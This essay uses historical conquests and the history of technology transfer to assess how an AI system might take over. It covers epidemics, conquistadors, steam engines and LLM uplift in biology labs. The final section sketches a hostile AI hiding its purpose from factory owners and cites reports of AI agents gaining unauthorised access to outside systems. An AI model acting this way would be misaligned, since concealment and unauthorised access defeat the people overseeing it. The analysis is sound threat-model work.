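Nobody knows how many people the Mexican epidemic killed. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, put the deaths at 5 to 8 million. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition* gives the same range and takes it to be a fifth to a third of a population of 25 million. The University of Idaho puts the population of the whole Aztec Empire at only about 5 million, so the two population figures must differ in whom they cover or how they were estimated. The historian Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was only "a mild attack of smallpox" with little further effect. McCaa (1995) used the Spanish and Nahuatl sources to dispute this in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*.

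Kokotajlo first replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, a small force that seemed able to conquer a region 10,000 times its size had still conquered one 1,000 times its size, which he found almost as alarming. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses and the survivors are ill, hungry or caring for others. Barnett is surely right that strength falls faster than numbers. But both men were arguing about a death rate much higher than the estimates for 1520, and Kokotajlo later thought a death rate of half was closer to the truth.

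He also pointed out that smallpox hit both sides. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition* names two leaders whose deaths demoralised the people of Mexico and made the conquest easier. One was Cuitláhuac, who succeeded Moctezuma, but the other, Maxixcatl, was a ruler of Tlaxcala and one of Cortés's most valuable friends. Even deaths among his allies could help Cortés. He reported that towns asked him to choose successors for lords who had died, which gave him a say in their politics without fighting.

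Kokotajlo added his limit about times of chaos in response to this debate, then removed it after more reading. By then he thought Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. His main reason was that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, though Restall's work casts some doubt on that claim. A 10% chance would be enough to show that small forces occasionally win, but it would also mean that Cortés would probably have lost without smallpox.

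Disease helped the Spaniards keep power more than it helped them gain it. Acuna-Soto and colleagues attribute another 7 to 17 million deaths to epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, long after Tenochtitlan fell. Kokotajlo thought disease became more important later, once it had left too few native people to compete with settlers from Europe.

Disease would give travellers to medieval Europe no such help, since people there already lived with smallpox, measles and plague. It might instead endanger the travellers. Most countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination in the 1970s, so younger travellers would probably have no protection against a disease that many local adults had survived in childhood.

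### Afonso's ports

Kokotajlo used Afonso de Albuquerque as his example of conquest without the help of epidemics. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he fought states that had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo wrote in his summary that by 1513 Afonso had completed his plan to seize the key ports around the Indian Ocean, but Afonso's record was more mixed than that.

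| Place | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hormuz | 1507 | Forced the city to pay tribute with fewer than 500 men, then left when several of his captains deserted |
| Calicut | January 1510 | Attacked the city, suffered a serious wound and withdrew with heavy losses |
| Goa | February 1510 | Took it with the help of Timoji, a local Hindu sea captain, and lost it in May |
| Goa | November 1510 | Retook it with about 1,500 Portuguese and some Indian troops |
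| Malacca | August 1511 | Took it with about 900 Portuguese and 200 to 300 Indian soldiers |
| Aden | March 1513 | Failed when the scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men |
| Hormuz | 1515 | Retook it |

Aden was one of the most important targets because it lay near the mouth of the Red Sea, through which spices reached Egypt and the Mediterranean. Without it, the Portuguese could not close that route for long. They failed at several places in the Indian Ocean, though Kokotajlo wrote that there were no other Indian Oceans for them to fail at conquering.

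Barnett answered that Afonso had taken trading ports, not civilisations, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a state in its own right, with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had. Both are right. Malacca shows that about 1,200 men could take a large, well-armed city without the help of an epidemic, but not that they could have marched inland. A port was the one kind of target where Portuguese ships could bring heavy guns close, land soldiers where they liked, and take everybody away if the attack failed. Someone who replied to *Predictions questions about conquistadors* described the Portuguese in India as a very minor power among many, and said they achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China.

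Kokotajlo also mentioned the British East India Company, a private trading firm that defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. Robert Clive commanded about 3,000 men there, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. He had arranged for Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's senior commanders, to hold back his part of the army. The victory led to the company's control of a province with tens of millions of people, without the help of an epidemic. The company took about another sixty years to become the dominant power in India, relying largely on Indian soldiers and taxes.

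### Expeditions that failed

Three victories are weak evidence if many similar expeditions failed. Kokotajlo guessed that there were one or two failures of similar size for each Spanish success in the Americas, and noted that the two most powerful states both fell to the first attempt to conquer them. Several of the failed expeditions involved veterans of the famous conquests.

| Leader and place | Date | Force | Outcome |
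|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán | 1517 | About 110 men | The Maya killed around half of them, and he died of his wounds |
| Juan Ponce de León, Florida | 1521 | About 200 people and 50 horses | The Calusa fatally wounded him, and the colonists left |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida | 1528 | About 300 men on the march inland, with 40 horses | Four survivors reached Mexico City in 1536 |
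| Hernando de Soto, south-eastern North America | 1539–43 | More than 600 men and 200 horses | He died in 1542, and about half his men reached Mexico |
| Francisco Vázquez de Coronado, south-western North America | 1540–42 | Over 300 Spaniards and more than 1,000 Mexican allies | He went home without founding a colony |

De Soto's expedition is the most informative failure. He had seen how to capture an empire as one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, and he brought more than three times as many men and horses as Pizarro had there. He repeatedly used the same tactic, taking a chief hostage and demanding food and porters. It usually worked until he reached the edge of that chief's territory, where the next people owed the hostage no allegiance. In October 1540, a chief he was holding led him into an ambush at the town of Mabila. The Spaniards burned the town and killed a great many people,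 but they lost much of their equipment and never found anything they could take over.

The Maya were hard to conquer for a similar reason. The same commenter under *Predictions questions about conquistadors* thought that Cortés and Pizarro had brought down new and very unpopular empires, while the Maya were more fragmented and therefore more resilient. The Spanish first tried to conquer Yucatán in 1527, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697.

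Some opponents also had time to learn. In Chile, a young Mapuche man named Lautaro spent several years as a servant to the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and got to know horses and cavalry. He escaped and taught his people to attack in waves so that the horses never got a rest. In 1553 his army destroyed Valdivia's force and killed Valdivia. Most Mapuche land stayed outside Spanish control for as long as Spain ruled Chile.

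Other small groups also succeeded. In 1537 Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada reached the highlands of present-day Colombia with fewer than 200 of his original several hundred men, and conquered the Muisca, who lived in well-organised chiefdoms. So Kokotajlo's ratio may be roughly right. But most of the successes were in places where people already paid taxes or tribute to a ruler whom the invaders could replace.

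The table below separates the causes for his three cases and de Soto.

| Cause | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso at Goa and Malacca | De Soto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better weapons | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Horses unknown to the enemy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Many local allies | Yes | Yes, after Cajamarca | Some | No |
| Epidemic before the final victory | Yes | Yes | No | No victory |
| Enemy already divided | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many small states |
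| Captured a powerful ruler | Yes | Yes | No | Local chiefs only |
| Reinforcements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Empire | Empire | Ports | Nothing |

No group in the table had better weapons as its only advantage, so none of these cases tests a technical lead by itself. De Soto comes closest, and he failed with a bigger lead than most travellers to Rome could hope for. His weapons and horses kept a few hundred people alive in hostile country for four years and won nearly every open battle, but they did not make anybody obey him once he had moved on. Kokotajlo's theory requires much more than this, because the travellers have to turn each victory into a larger army.

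A large technological lead may not be enough either. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay pointed to Japan in the 1850s, when American and European steam warships forced it to open its ports. The technological gap was probably no smaller than the one in Mexico, but Japan modernised its army and economy without falling under foreign rule. The commenter thought this was because Japan's leaders were not at a disadvantage in experience or cunning. They knew a good deal about China's defeat in the First Opium War a decade earlier, whereas Atahualpa had never heard of the Aztecs.

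### One or two foreigners with guns

The conquistadors arrived as armed companies, but a lone traveller would be more like the sailors who ended up in the Pacific islands around 1800 and sometimes brought a local ruler his first effective guns.

In 1790 Hawaiians captured a small American schooner, the *Fair American*, and killed everyone aboard except Isaac Davis, a Welsh sailor. Around the same time Kamehameha, who ruled part of the island of Hawaii, detained John Young, the English boatswain of another ship. The two men tried to escape, failed, and went to work for him. They handled the schooner's cannon in battle and helped train his soldiers. Kamehameha defeated the army of Maui that year, conquered Oahu in 1795, and in 1810 persuaded the ruler of Kauai, the last independent island, to accept his authority.

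Young and Davis did extremely well for captured sailors. Kamehameha gave them land and high-born wives, and Young governed the island of Hawaii for about ten years. His granddaughter became queen by marriage. But Kamehameha was the king, and his descendants ruled until 1872. Davis died in 1810, apparently poisoned by some chiefs after he warned the ruler of Kauai about an assassination plot. Kamehameha's rivals also bought muskets and had foreign gunners, so his victories depended on his skill as a general and on how many guns he could get from visiting traders, as well as on the two men's help.

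Charles Savage had a shorter career in Fiji. He survived a shipwreck in 1808 and took muskets to Bau, a small island whose chief, Naulivou, was fighting his neighbours. Savage became famous as a marksman and married several women of high rank. In 1813 he died in a skirmish on another island, and his enemies ate him. Bau kept growing stronger after his death. Early European writers gave him much of the credit for its rise, but later historians have been more doubtful, because Bau was already powerful when he arrived and its fighters had few muskets.

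A newcomer did occasionally take power. James Brooke, an Englishman with an armed private schooner, reached Sarawak in northern Borneo in 1839, when its governor was struggling to put down a revolt against the sultan of Brunei. Brooke helped end the revolt and became Sarawak's ruler in 1841. His family ruled it for about a century. Besides his schooner, Brooke had money and, within a few years, the support of British warships, which attacked his enemies.

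Rulers had relatives, followers and a recognised claim to the throne, which their foreign advisers lacked. Once a ruler's own men could load and aim a cannon, he needed the foreigner less. A traveller who could keep producing new weapons would be harder to replace than Davis or Savage, who could use guns but not make them. Kokotajlo imagined an AI takeover in which some humans defeat others with the help of AI advisers, who have somehow become the real rulers by the end. Young and Davis spent twenty years helping a man conquer a kingdom, but he was still in charge at the end.

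### Help from outside

Spain and Portugal never sent anything like their full strength, and in that sense Kokotajlo was right that all three Iberian conquests were more or less completed without support from home. But Cortés could not have fought the final siege with only the people he landed with. After the retreat from Tenochtitlan, he kept receiving men, horses and gunpowder from ships that put in at Veracruz, some of which had come for Narváez and some to trade. At the end of December 1520 he counted about 590 Spaniards. Four months later he had just over 900, so more than a third had arrived since the new year.

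Reinforcements doubled Pizarro's force before he marched on Cuzco, and other colonies sent extensive help when Manco Inca rebelled. Afonso could expect a fleet from Lisbon every year. Even Kamehameha, who was Hawaiian himself, got most of his guns and powder from passing ships. In each case, other people ran the mines, forges and powder mills, often thousands of miles away.

Time travellers would have to do without this. Each dead horse or broken gun would permanently reduce their lead unless they could find or make a replacement locally. Kokotajlo noted that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences because they claimed to represent a great king. Their hosts had reason to believe that killing them might bring a bigger army, and after 1520 the hosts had seen more ships arrive. Time travellers could make the same claim, but it would become less convincing with each year that no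 reinforcements came.

The career of Filipe de Brito, a Portuguese adventurer in what is now Myanmar, shows how badly a small group could fare when it ran short of supplies. Around 1600, while working for the king of Arakan, he took charge of the port of Syriam, then broke with the king and ruled it himself. He held Syriam for more than a decade with Portuguese soldiers and local allies. In 1613 the Burmese king Anaukpetlun besieged the town. De Brito was short of gunpowder, reportedly because the man he had sent to Bengal to buy more had run off with the money. The Burmese took the town and impaled de Brito.

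## How long it takes to turn knowledge into working machines

De Brito lost Syriam because he lacked gunpowder, which has only three ingredients. A steam engine is harder to make because it depends on several industries at once. Suppose a few dozen travellers reach Rome with a thorough understanding of steam engines but no tools, and the emperor gives them workshops, labourers and money. They would still have to turn ore, wood and clay into a machine that nobody in the empire had seen.

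### From ore to a moving piston

Their best first choice would probably be Newcomen's design of 1712, because it tolerates poor workmanship. A boiler fills an upright cylinder with steam, and a jet of cold water condenses it, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushes the piston down, pulling one end of a rocking beam whose other end works a pump. The steam is barely above atmospheric pressure, so a weak boiler will do, and a layer of water on top of the piston seals the gap around it.

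The 1712 cylinder was brass, 21 inches across and nearly eight feet long. If its walls were an inch thick, it weighed close to a ton. Roman founders cast bronze statues larger than life, usually in pieces, and some Roman pumps had bronze cylinders a few inches wide with fitted pistons. The travellers would therefore find founders with the right skills but no experience of casting a cylinder this large, and those founders would probably spoil several castings before they got a good one.

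| Link in the chain | What Rome had | What the travellers would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ore and fuel | Iron mines, charcoal, some coal in Britain | Coke, and a way to tell good ore and coal from bad |
| Iron | Small furnaces that made lumps of wrought iron | Furnaces that melt iron in quantity |
| Cylinder | Bronze casting, small pump cylinders | A single casting nearly eight feet long, later in iron |
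| Boring | Small lathes, files, water wheels | A long straight bar, firm bearings, hard cutters |
| Boiler and pipes | Copper and lead sheet, rivets, solder | Seams that stay tight when hot |
| A job for the engine | Flooded mines | A mine with cheap coal beside it |

Where the travellers worked would depend on the last row. Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that most of its early buyers owned coal mines. Many of Rome's flooded mines were in Spain, far from any coal being mined. The Romans burned coal in Britain, so the travellers would do better there, though they would be far from the emperor who was protecting them.

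A state could afford one or two bronze engines, but British builders changed to iron cylinders from the 1720s because brass was so expensive. Roman furnaces produced iron as a spongy, unmelted lump full of waste, which smiths hammered into bars. To cast an iron cylinder, the travellers would need a blast furnace, a taller structure in which bellows keep the fire hot enough for the iron to absorb carbon and run out as a liquid. Water wheels could drive the bellows, and the Romans built good water wheels. At Barbegal in southern France, sixteen of them ground flour on one hillside. Fuel would be a bigger problem, since a single charcoal furnace in eighteenth-century England used the wood from several thousand acres.

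The iron would also have to be consistent in quality. Sulphur makes iron crack when hot, and phosphorus makes it brittle when cold. Cast iron that cools too fast becomes so hard that a cutter skids off it, and one hard patch can push the cutter off course. A traveller who knew all this would have no laboratory to test the iron. Ironmasters judged a batch by breaking a piece and looking at the grain, which takes practice.

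With hindsight, the travellers might skip straight to high-pressure steam engines like those Richard Trevithick built around 1800. These needed no vacuum, and their cylinders were much smaller and so easier to cast and bore. But a strong boiler is hard to make, and one of Trevithick's exploded at Greenwich in 1803 and killed several men. After a similar accident in Rome, the travellers could lose the emperor's support.

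### Watt's wait for a round cylinder

Newcomen's engine wasted most of its heat. The cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to warm it again. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, and he patented the idea in January 1769. He could no longer seal the piston with water, because the water would have cooled the cylinder, so he needed a piston that fitted closely all the way down the cylinder.

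He could not get a good enough cylinder. According to History of Information, he had to use one of hammered iron, which was out of round and leaked, and he tried to plug the gap with leather, cork, soaked paper and horse dung. John Smeaton, the leading engineer of the day, put up a new boring mill at the Carron ironworks in 1769, but *Early Boring Mills*, from Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, calls it "by no means satisfactory". In mills of that kind, the cutter tended to follow the hole already in the casting, even if it was crooked.

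John Wilkinson, an ironmaster at Bersham in Wales, found a way to bore cylinders accurately in about 1775. Because a cylinder is open at both ends, he could run a heavy bar through it and support the bar in bearings outside. A water wheel turned the bar while a cutting head moved slowly along it. Some accounts confuse this invention with the method of boring cannon that Wilkinson patented in 1774, but a cannon is closed at one end, so a bar can't pass through it.

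Watt told Smeaton he could now promise a 72-inch cylinder that was out of true by no more than "the thickness of a thin sixpence". A sixpence of the time was a little under a millimetre thick, so the maximum error was about one part in 2,000. Watt's first two full-size commercial engines started work in March 1776, seven years after the patent.

Bad cylinders caused only part of that delay. Watt's first backer, John Roebuck, went bankrupt in 1773, and Watt spent much of the period surveying canals to support his family. But according to Grace's Guide, he could make no practical progress until Wilkinson supplied him with cylinders. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for a bar from Wilkinson's mill, *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, attributes the engine's success entirely to a steam-tight fit between piston and cylinder.

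The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles wrote in *Lives of Boulton and Watt* that Watt's engine had still made no profit thirteen years after it was patented, and that Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sometimes had to borrow from friends to pay their workmen. By then mine owners owed them £4,320 a year for the use of their pumping engines, so the business was about to recover, but an emperor funding similar work might already have lost patience.

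Travellers who remembered Wilkinson's arrangement could skip Smeaton's mistake. Grace feared that societies lose such intermediate steps, but museums happen to have kept this one. The travellers would still have to make the boring bar. The surviving one is about five and a half metres long, and a bent bar would bore an inaccurate cylinder. The Coalbrookdale ironworks, whose boring bars kept breaking, ordered a new one from an anchor smith in 1734 and could specify only that it should be "as true as may be".

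The dates in Grace's Guide for Boulton and Watt's own boring mill give some idea of how long this fitting and adjusting takes. They first ran the mill on 1 December 1796, when Wilkinson's principle was already two decades old, but it vibrated. Their engineers changed some of the gears, replaced others with belts, then ordered a larger bar, and put the big mill to work in October 1799. Its first cylinder, 64 inches across, took 27.5 days to bore, a rate of about thirteen a year. The firm knew the design, could study working examples and employed some of the best mechanics in the world, yet it took almost three years to get one machine right, and travellers working with Roman smiths would probably take longer.

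### Why cheap steel comes late

A traveller could explain to a Roman in a minute the steelmaking process that Henry Bessemer announced in 1856. Steel contains less carbon than cast iron, so the process blows air through molten cast iron, and the oxygen burns away the carbon in about twenty minutes. The burning also keeps the metal liquid without extra fuel.

The plant is harder to build. The converter is a tilting iron vessel that holds several tons of molten iron, which a blast furnace has to supply. A steam engine must drive the air in hard enough to stop the metal running down into the air holes. Workers then have to tip the vessel, lift the ingots and squeeze them into rails or plates between rollers, which are heavy castings turned smooth on a large lathe. The first Bessemer plants were built mostly from hundreds of tons of cast and wrought iron, and steel was strictly necessary only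 for the cutting tools. Later plants used Bessemer steel, which made them cheaper to build.

As one of Grace's readers noted, a farming society has little labour to spare. Suppose 90 of every 100 workers in a province are farmers, and they grow just enough food for everyone. If the travellers take two of every 90 farmers for an ironworks, the remaining 88 must each grow about 2% more or some people will go hungry. A bad harvest can easily reduce output by more than that.

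For a first engine this hardly matters. Building the Baths of Caracalla in Rome occupied several thousand workers for about five years, so an emperor could find 2,000 for a project he cared about. It matters more for larger projects. Suppose that a steelworks and its machines require 1,000 tonnes of iron, and that Roman methods take ten worker-days per kilogram, counting the woodcutters and charcoal burners. At 250 days a year, 2,000 workers would need 20 years. If a blast furnace cut the labour to one day per kilogram, they would need two years. These figures are invented, but they show why the order of construction matters. A blast furnace is mostly stone and clay, so the travellers could build it before they had much iron, then use it to make the iron for everything else.

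A plant can work perfectly as a machine and still fail because of chemistry. Bessemer had experimented with low-phosphorus iron without realising that the phosphorus mattered. The ironmasters who bought licences from him used ordinary British iron, which contained more phosphorus, and got brittle steel. Removing the phosphorus became practical only in 1879, when Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist lined the converter with a different kind of brick. A traveller who remembered only to blow air through the iron would repeat the licensees' failure, but remembering the brick lining too might save more than twenty years.

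### Transfers that went quickly, and some that did not

Some transfers of technology have gone much faster than the history of the steam engine suggests. Kokotajlo answered Grace's doubts about bicycles by citing the ships that Martín López built for Cortés. After the retreat from Tenochtitlan in 1520, López, a shipwright, directed Tlaxcalan carpenters and labourers in building thirteen small sailing vessels. Porters carried the pieces about fifty miles to the lake, workers dug a canal to float the ships, and Cortés launched them at the end of April 1521, about seven months after the work began. The Tlaxcalans had never built such ships, but López had experience building them and iron fittings, ropes and sails from the vessels Cortés had stripped at Veracruz.

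When gunpowder ran low during the siege, a soldier who said he had learned about siege engines in Italy offered to build a catapult. He had timber similar to López's and could draw on the same carpenters, but the first stone went straight up and came down on the machine. Most time travellers would be more like the soldier, who had apparently picked up his knowledge by hearing and watching, than like López, who had done his job many times before.

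Japanese smiths copied Portuguese guns almost as quickly. In 1543 the lord of the island of Tanegashima bought two matchlocks from Portuguese traders and told a swordsmith to reproduce them. The smith could forge a barrel but could not close its rear end securely, because that took a screw and Japanese metalworkers apparently did not make screws. A gunsmith who arrived with the Portuguese the following year showed him how. Within another year or so the island had made dozens of guns, and by 1575 armies on the mainland were using thousands of them, according to the traditional accounts. The swordsmiths already had nearly all the necessary skills and only had to learn how to close the barrel.

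A later Japanese project is closer to the travellers' situation. In the early 1850s Shimazu Nariakira, lord of the Satsuma domain, had his craftsmen build a steam engine from a translated Dutch book. They had no engine to copy and nobody to teach them. By 1855, after about four years, they had one running in a small ship. Dutch naval officers who saw it a few years later admired the achievement, but estimated that because of leaks and other faults it produced only two or three horsepower, when an engine of that size should have produced about twelve.

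After 1868 the Meiji government took a quicker and more expensive route by hiring foreign engineers, buying complete machines and sending students abroad. British engineers began building Japan's first railway in 1870, and it opened in 1872 with British locomotives. Japanese workshops did not build a locomotive until 1893, and they did so with some imported parts and under the direction of Richard Trevithick's grandson, an Englishman. Making iron was even harder. The government bought a British ironworks for Kamaishi, started it in 1880 and gave up within about two years, partly because it lacked suitable fuel. A private owner then made iron there with smaller furnaces. The state's next large ironworks, at Yawata, opened in 1901 with German equipment, but it had to shut its blast furnace in 1902 and did not run properly until 1904.

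China's first modern steelworks, at Hanyang, produced brittle rails for about a decade after it opened in 1894 because its converters could not remove the high levels of phosphorus in its ore. Zhang Zhidong, the governor who founded the works, had ordered the converters from Britain before anyone tested the ore. Gilchrist and Thomas had published the remedy in 1879, but nobody in charge of the order realised that it applied to their ore.

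Muhammad Ali's attempt to industrialize Egypt is the best-known disappointment. He took power in 1805, and from about 1816 he built state cotton mills, shipyards and arms factories with European machines and mechanics. By the 1830s he had around thirty cotton mills and tens of thousands of workers, many of them conscripts. Egypt had almost no coal and little wood, so animals turned most of the machines. They turned them unevenly, and the machines often broke down. An 1838 treaty ended the state monopolies that protected the mills, and in 1841 the European powers made him reduce his army, a major customer of the factories. Most of the factories had closed by about 1850.

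Historians disagree about whether the treaty killed Egyptian industry or the industry was already failing. Japan's experience gives some support to the second view, because Japan industrialized even though treaties held its tariffs to about 5% for most of the Meiji period. Japan had coal, a large home market, and private firms ready to take over works that the state could not run.

| Project | Time | Skilled craftsmen | Sample to copy | Imported parts | Experienced instructor | Result |
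|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| López's ships | 7 months | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Won control of the lake |
| Siege catapult | Weeks | Yes | No | No | No | Failed at the first shot |
| Tanegashima guns | 1–2 years | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for one part | Dozens of working guns |
| Satsuma steam engine | About 4 years | Yes | No | No | No | Ran at about a fifth of its power |
| First railway in Japan | 2 years | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ran well |
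| First locomotive built in Japan | 21 years after the railway | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Ran well |
| Hanyang steel | More than 10 years | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brittle rails until a refit |
| Egyptian cotton mills | A few years to start | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most closed within about 30 years |

Every quick success combined an experienced instructor with either skilled craftsmen or imported parts. Importing parts is the fastest way to get a working machine, but it leaves the buyer dependent on the supplier, which is why Japan had trains two decades before it could build a locomotive. The quick successes were also small. López needed thirteen boats for one campaign, whereas Muhammad Ali needed mills that could run for decades and cover their costs.

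Travellers to Rome would find plenty of good craftsmen, but they would have no sample machine to copy and no imported parts. The travellers would be the only instructors, and most of them would never have done the work themselves. The nearest match in the table is the Satsuma steam engine, though the Satsuma craftsmen had experience casting cannon, which no Roman had.

### Good advice and unpractised hands

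Satsuma's builders had a detailed book but nobody to show them what to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a modern version of that situation in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to teach themselves five biology tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best language models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

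The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made things worse. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with the models and 12% without, so both groups did much worse than expected and the predicted gap did not appear.

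The models seem to have helped a little with individual tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five, and finished one of those about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They also calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

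Advice seems to help more with desk work than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and computer exercises, and those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. The tasks differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows people what to do with their hands. The Tanegashima smith needed similar help with his screw.

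Much of the advice the novices got was wrong, so lack of practice was not their only problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models for one task, which began with a planning step people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 went on to succeed. The paper found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them, and that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. At most 41% of those 29 succeeded at the bench, so at least 17 failed despite having a workable plan and a full set of equipment.

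The trial ran from June to August 2025, so participants mostly used models that are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, added that such a trial measures a model's ability together with people's skill at using it. For example, 40% of the participants with access to the models never gave them a picture of their work.

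Other evidence suggests that advice helps more. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the British government's AI Security Institute as finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. That is compatible with the trial, in which a few novices in both groups also succeeded. In 2026, Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, was preparing a new study of novices, according to *Active Site*, a page from the research fellowship programme MATS. As of October 2026, nobody had published a randomised laboratory trial that used that year's models.

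A Roman bronze founder would be a much better pupil than these participants because he would already know how metal behaves, but he would have much less to work with. Hong and colleagues supplied every instrument and material and left out the work of setting up a laboratory, so their trial tested know-how with the production chain already in place. The travellers would have to develop the know-how and the production chain together.

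### An estimate for Rome

These cases allow a rough estimate, assuming a few dozen travellers, including engineers and a chemist, who have the support of an emperor and his successors. The estimate is a judgement based on a handful of loosely similar projects, and another person could reasonably raise or lower any of the figures by half.

| Milestone | Estimated years after arrival | What takes the time |
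|---|---|---|
| One Newcomen engine pumping out a mine | 5–15 | Learning Latin, large castings, leaks |
| Bored iron cylinders, and engines that pay for themselves | 15–40 | Blast furnaces, a boring mill, training mechanics |
| Cheap steel and locally made machine tools | 40–90 | Iron supply, spare labour, unsuitable ore |
| An economy like Britain's in 1850 | 70–150 | Farming, transport, training enough people |

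The early figures start from Satsuma's four years and allow extra time for a new language, castings of an untried size and the lack of cannon founders. Japan suggests a lower limit for the last row. It took nearly 40 years to make its own locomotives and steel, even though it could buy almost anything from industrialised countries. Travellers who had to make everything locally would probably need at least twice as long.

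The upper limit comes from Britain, which took 138 years to get from Newcomen's engine in 1712 to the industry it had in 1850, without anyone knowing where it was heading. The travellers would know, which should save them decades. But Rome lacked the blast furnaces, printed books, clockmakers and cannon foundries that Britain already had in 1712. If catching up with the Britain of 1712 takes about as long as hindsight saves, the travellers would need around 140 years in total.

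Kokotajlo's figure of 20 years would therefore be enough for a few engines at a few mines, and his 200 years would probably be more than enough for an industrial economy. Neither the estimate nor his figures include the chance that the project fails, as Muhammad Ali's mostly did. Rome's politics make that a serious possibility. A project that began in 337, the year Constantine died, and took the full 150 years would still have been unfinished when the last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476.

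## How an AI system differs from a time traveller

The travellers in Rome would spend most of their 70 to 150 years making things that a modern company can buy. An AI system would avoid nearly all of that work, and it could copy itself, which no traveller can do. But people can, in some form, switch an AI system off, replay the same conversation with it a thousand times to look for lies, and set a second system to watch it, none of which Romans could do with a traveller.

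### A world that already has factories

Watt waited years for a cylinder round enough for his steam engine. Today an engineer who doesn't know how to smelt iron can send a drawing to a machine shop and receive a far more accurate part within weeks. An AI system could do the same if it could email the shop and pay the bill. It would then avoid most of the obstacles that stopped Thwaites from making a good toaster and would stop Grace's bicycle expert.

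Kruel underrated this advantage when he compared an AI system's supercomputer to machine guns that the travellers could not replace. Companies already rented out computers by the hour in 2012, so a system with money could have got more computing power without building a chip factory.

Alexander gave Patel a more ambitious example. He said OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla, so a company with superintelligence could buy their factories and use them to make robots. The fastest factory conversion he and Kokotajlo could find was American bomber production in the Second World War, which took about three years from the first decision to producing a bomber an hour. They guessed that superintelligences could do it in one year, partly because the wartime managers had made a lot of silly mistakes. Patel objected that a bomber was much simpler than a humanoid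 robot, and Alexander replied that the factories of the 1940s were simpler too.

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which became famous for producing a bomber an hour, shows what a country can build in three years when it already has steel, machine tools and people who know how to run an assembly line. It is poor evidence about converting car factories, because it was a new building on farmland.

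Alexander also assumed that the American government would help the AI systems because it would be racing China. In AI 2027, the systems ask for special zones with few regulations, and human workers arrive by bus to build the factories. This resembles Constantine's Rome, where the travellers have the ruler's support. Without a race, Alexander thought, the systems might stay in their data centre until somebody agreed to let them out. A hostile AI system would have to hide its purpose from the factories' owners or get control of equipment without their consent. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that AI agents under test had gained access to outside organisations' systems without permission. Such access is far short of running a factory, but a traveller in Rome would have to go in person to anything he wanted to control.

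Existing factories are less useful for inventions that go far beyond today's technology. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and developing them took about two decades. A superintelligence that wanted a completely different kind of computer might have to invent the machines that make it, and perhaps the machines that make those. It would have the same problem as Grace's chip engineer, although it would start with much better tools.

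An AI system would also know its hosts far better than a traveller would. That would help most at the beginning, which one of Grace's readers thought was the hardest part of conquest. Language models have been trained on enormous amounts of text in dozens of languages, including laws, company reports and histories of past conquests. They would not have to spend years learning the local language, as travellers might with Latin. But that text mostly leaves out private conversations and know-how.

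### How many copies computers could run

An AI system can make its own followers, whereas a lone conqueror has to win them over. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how many an AI system could make. He deliberately assumed that each would be no cleverer than a person and could do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer.

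His argument depends on the fact that training an AI system takes an enormous amount of computing, while running a copy of the finished system takes very little. Whoever trained the first human-level system would therefore have enough computers to run a great many copies of it.

Karnofsky used a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed the system would arrive around 2036. He calculated that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one, so he thought there might soon be billions.

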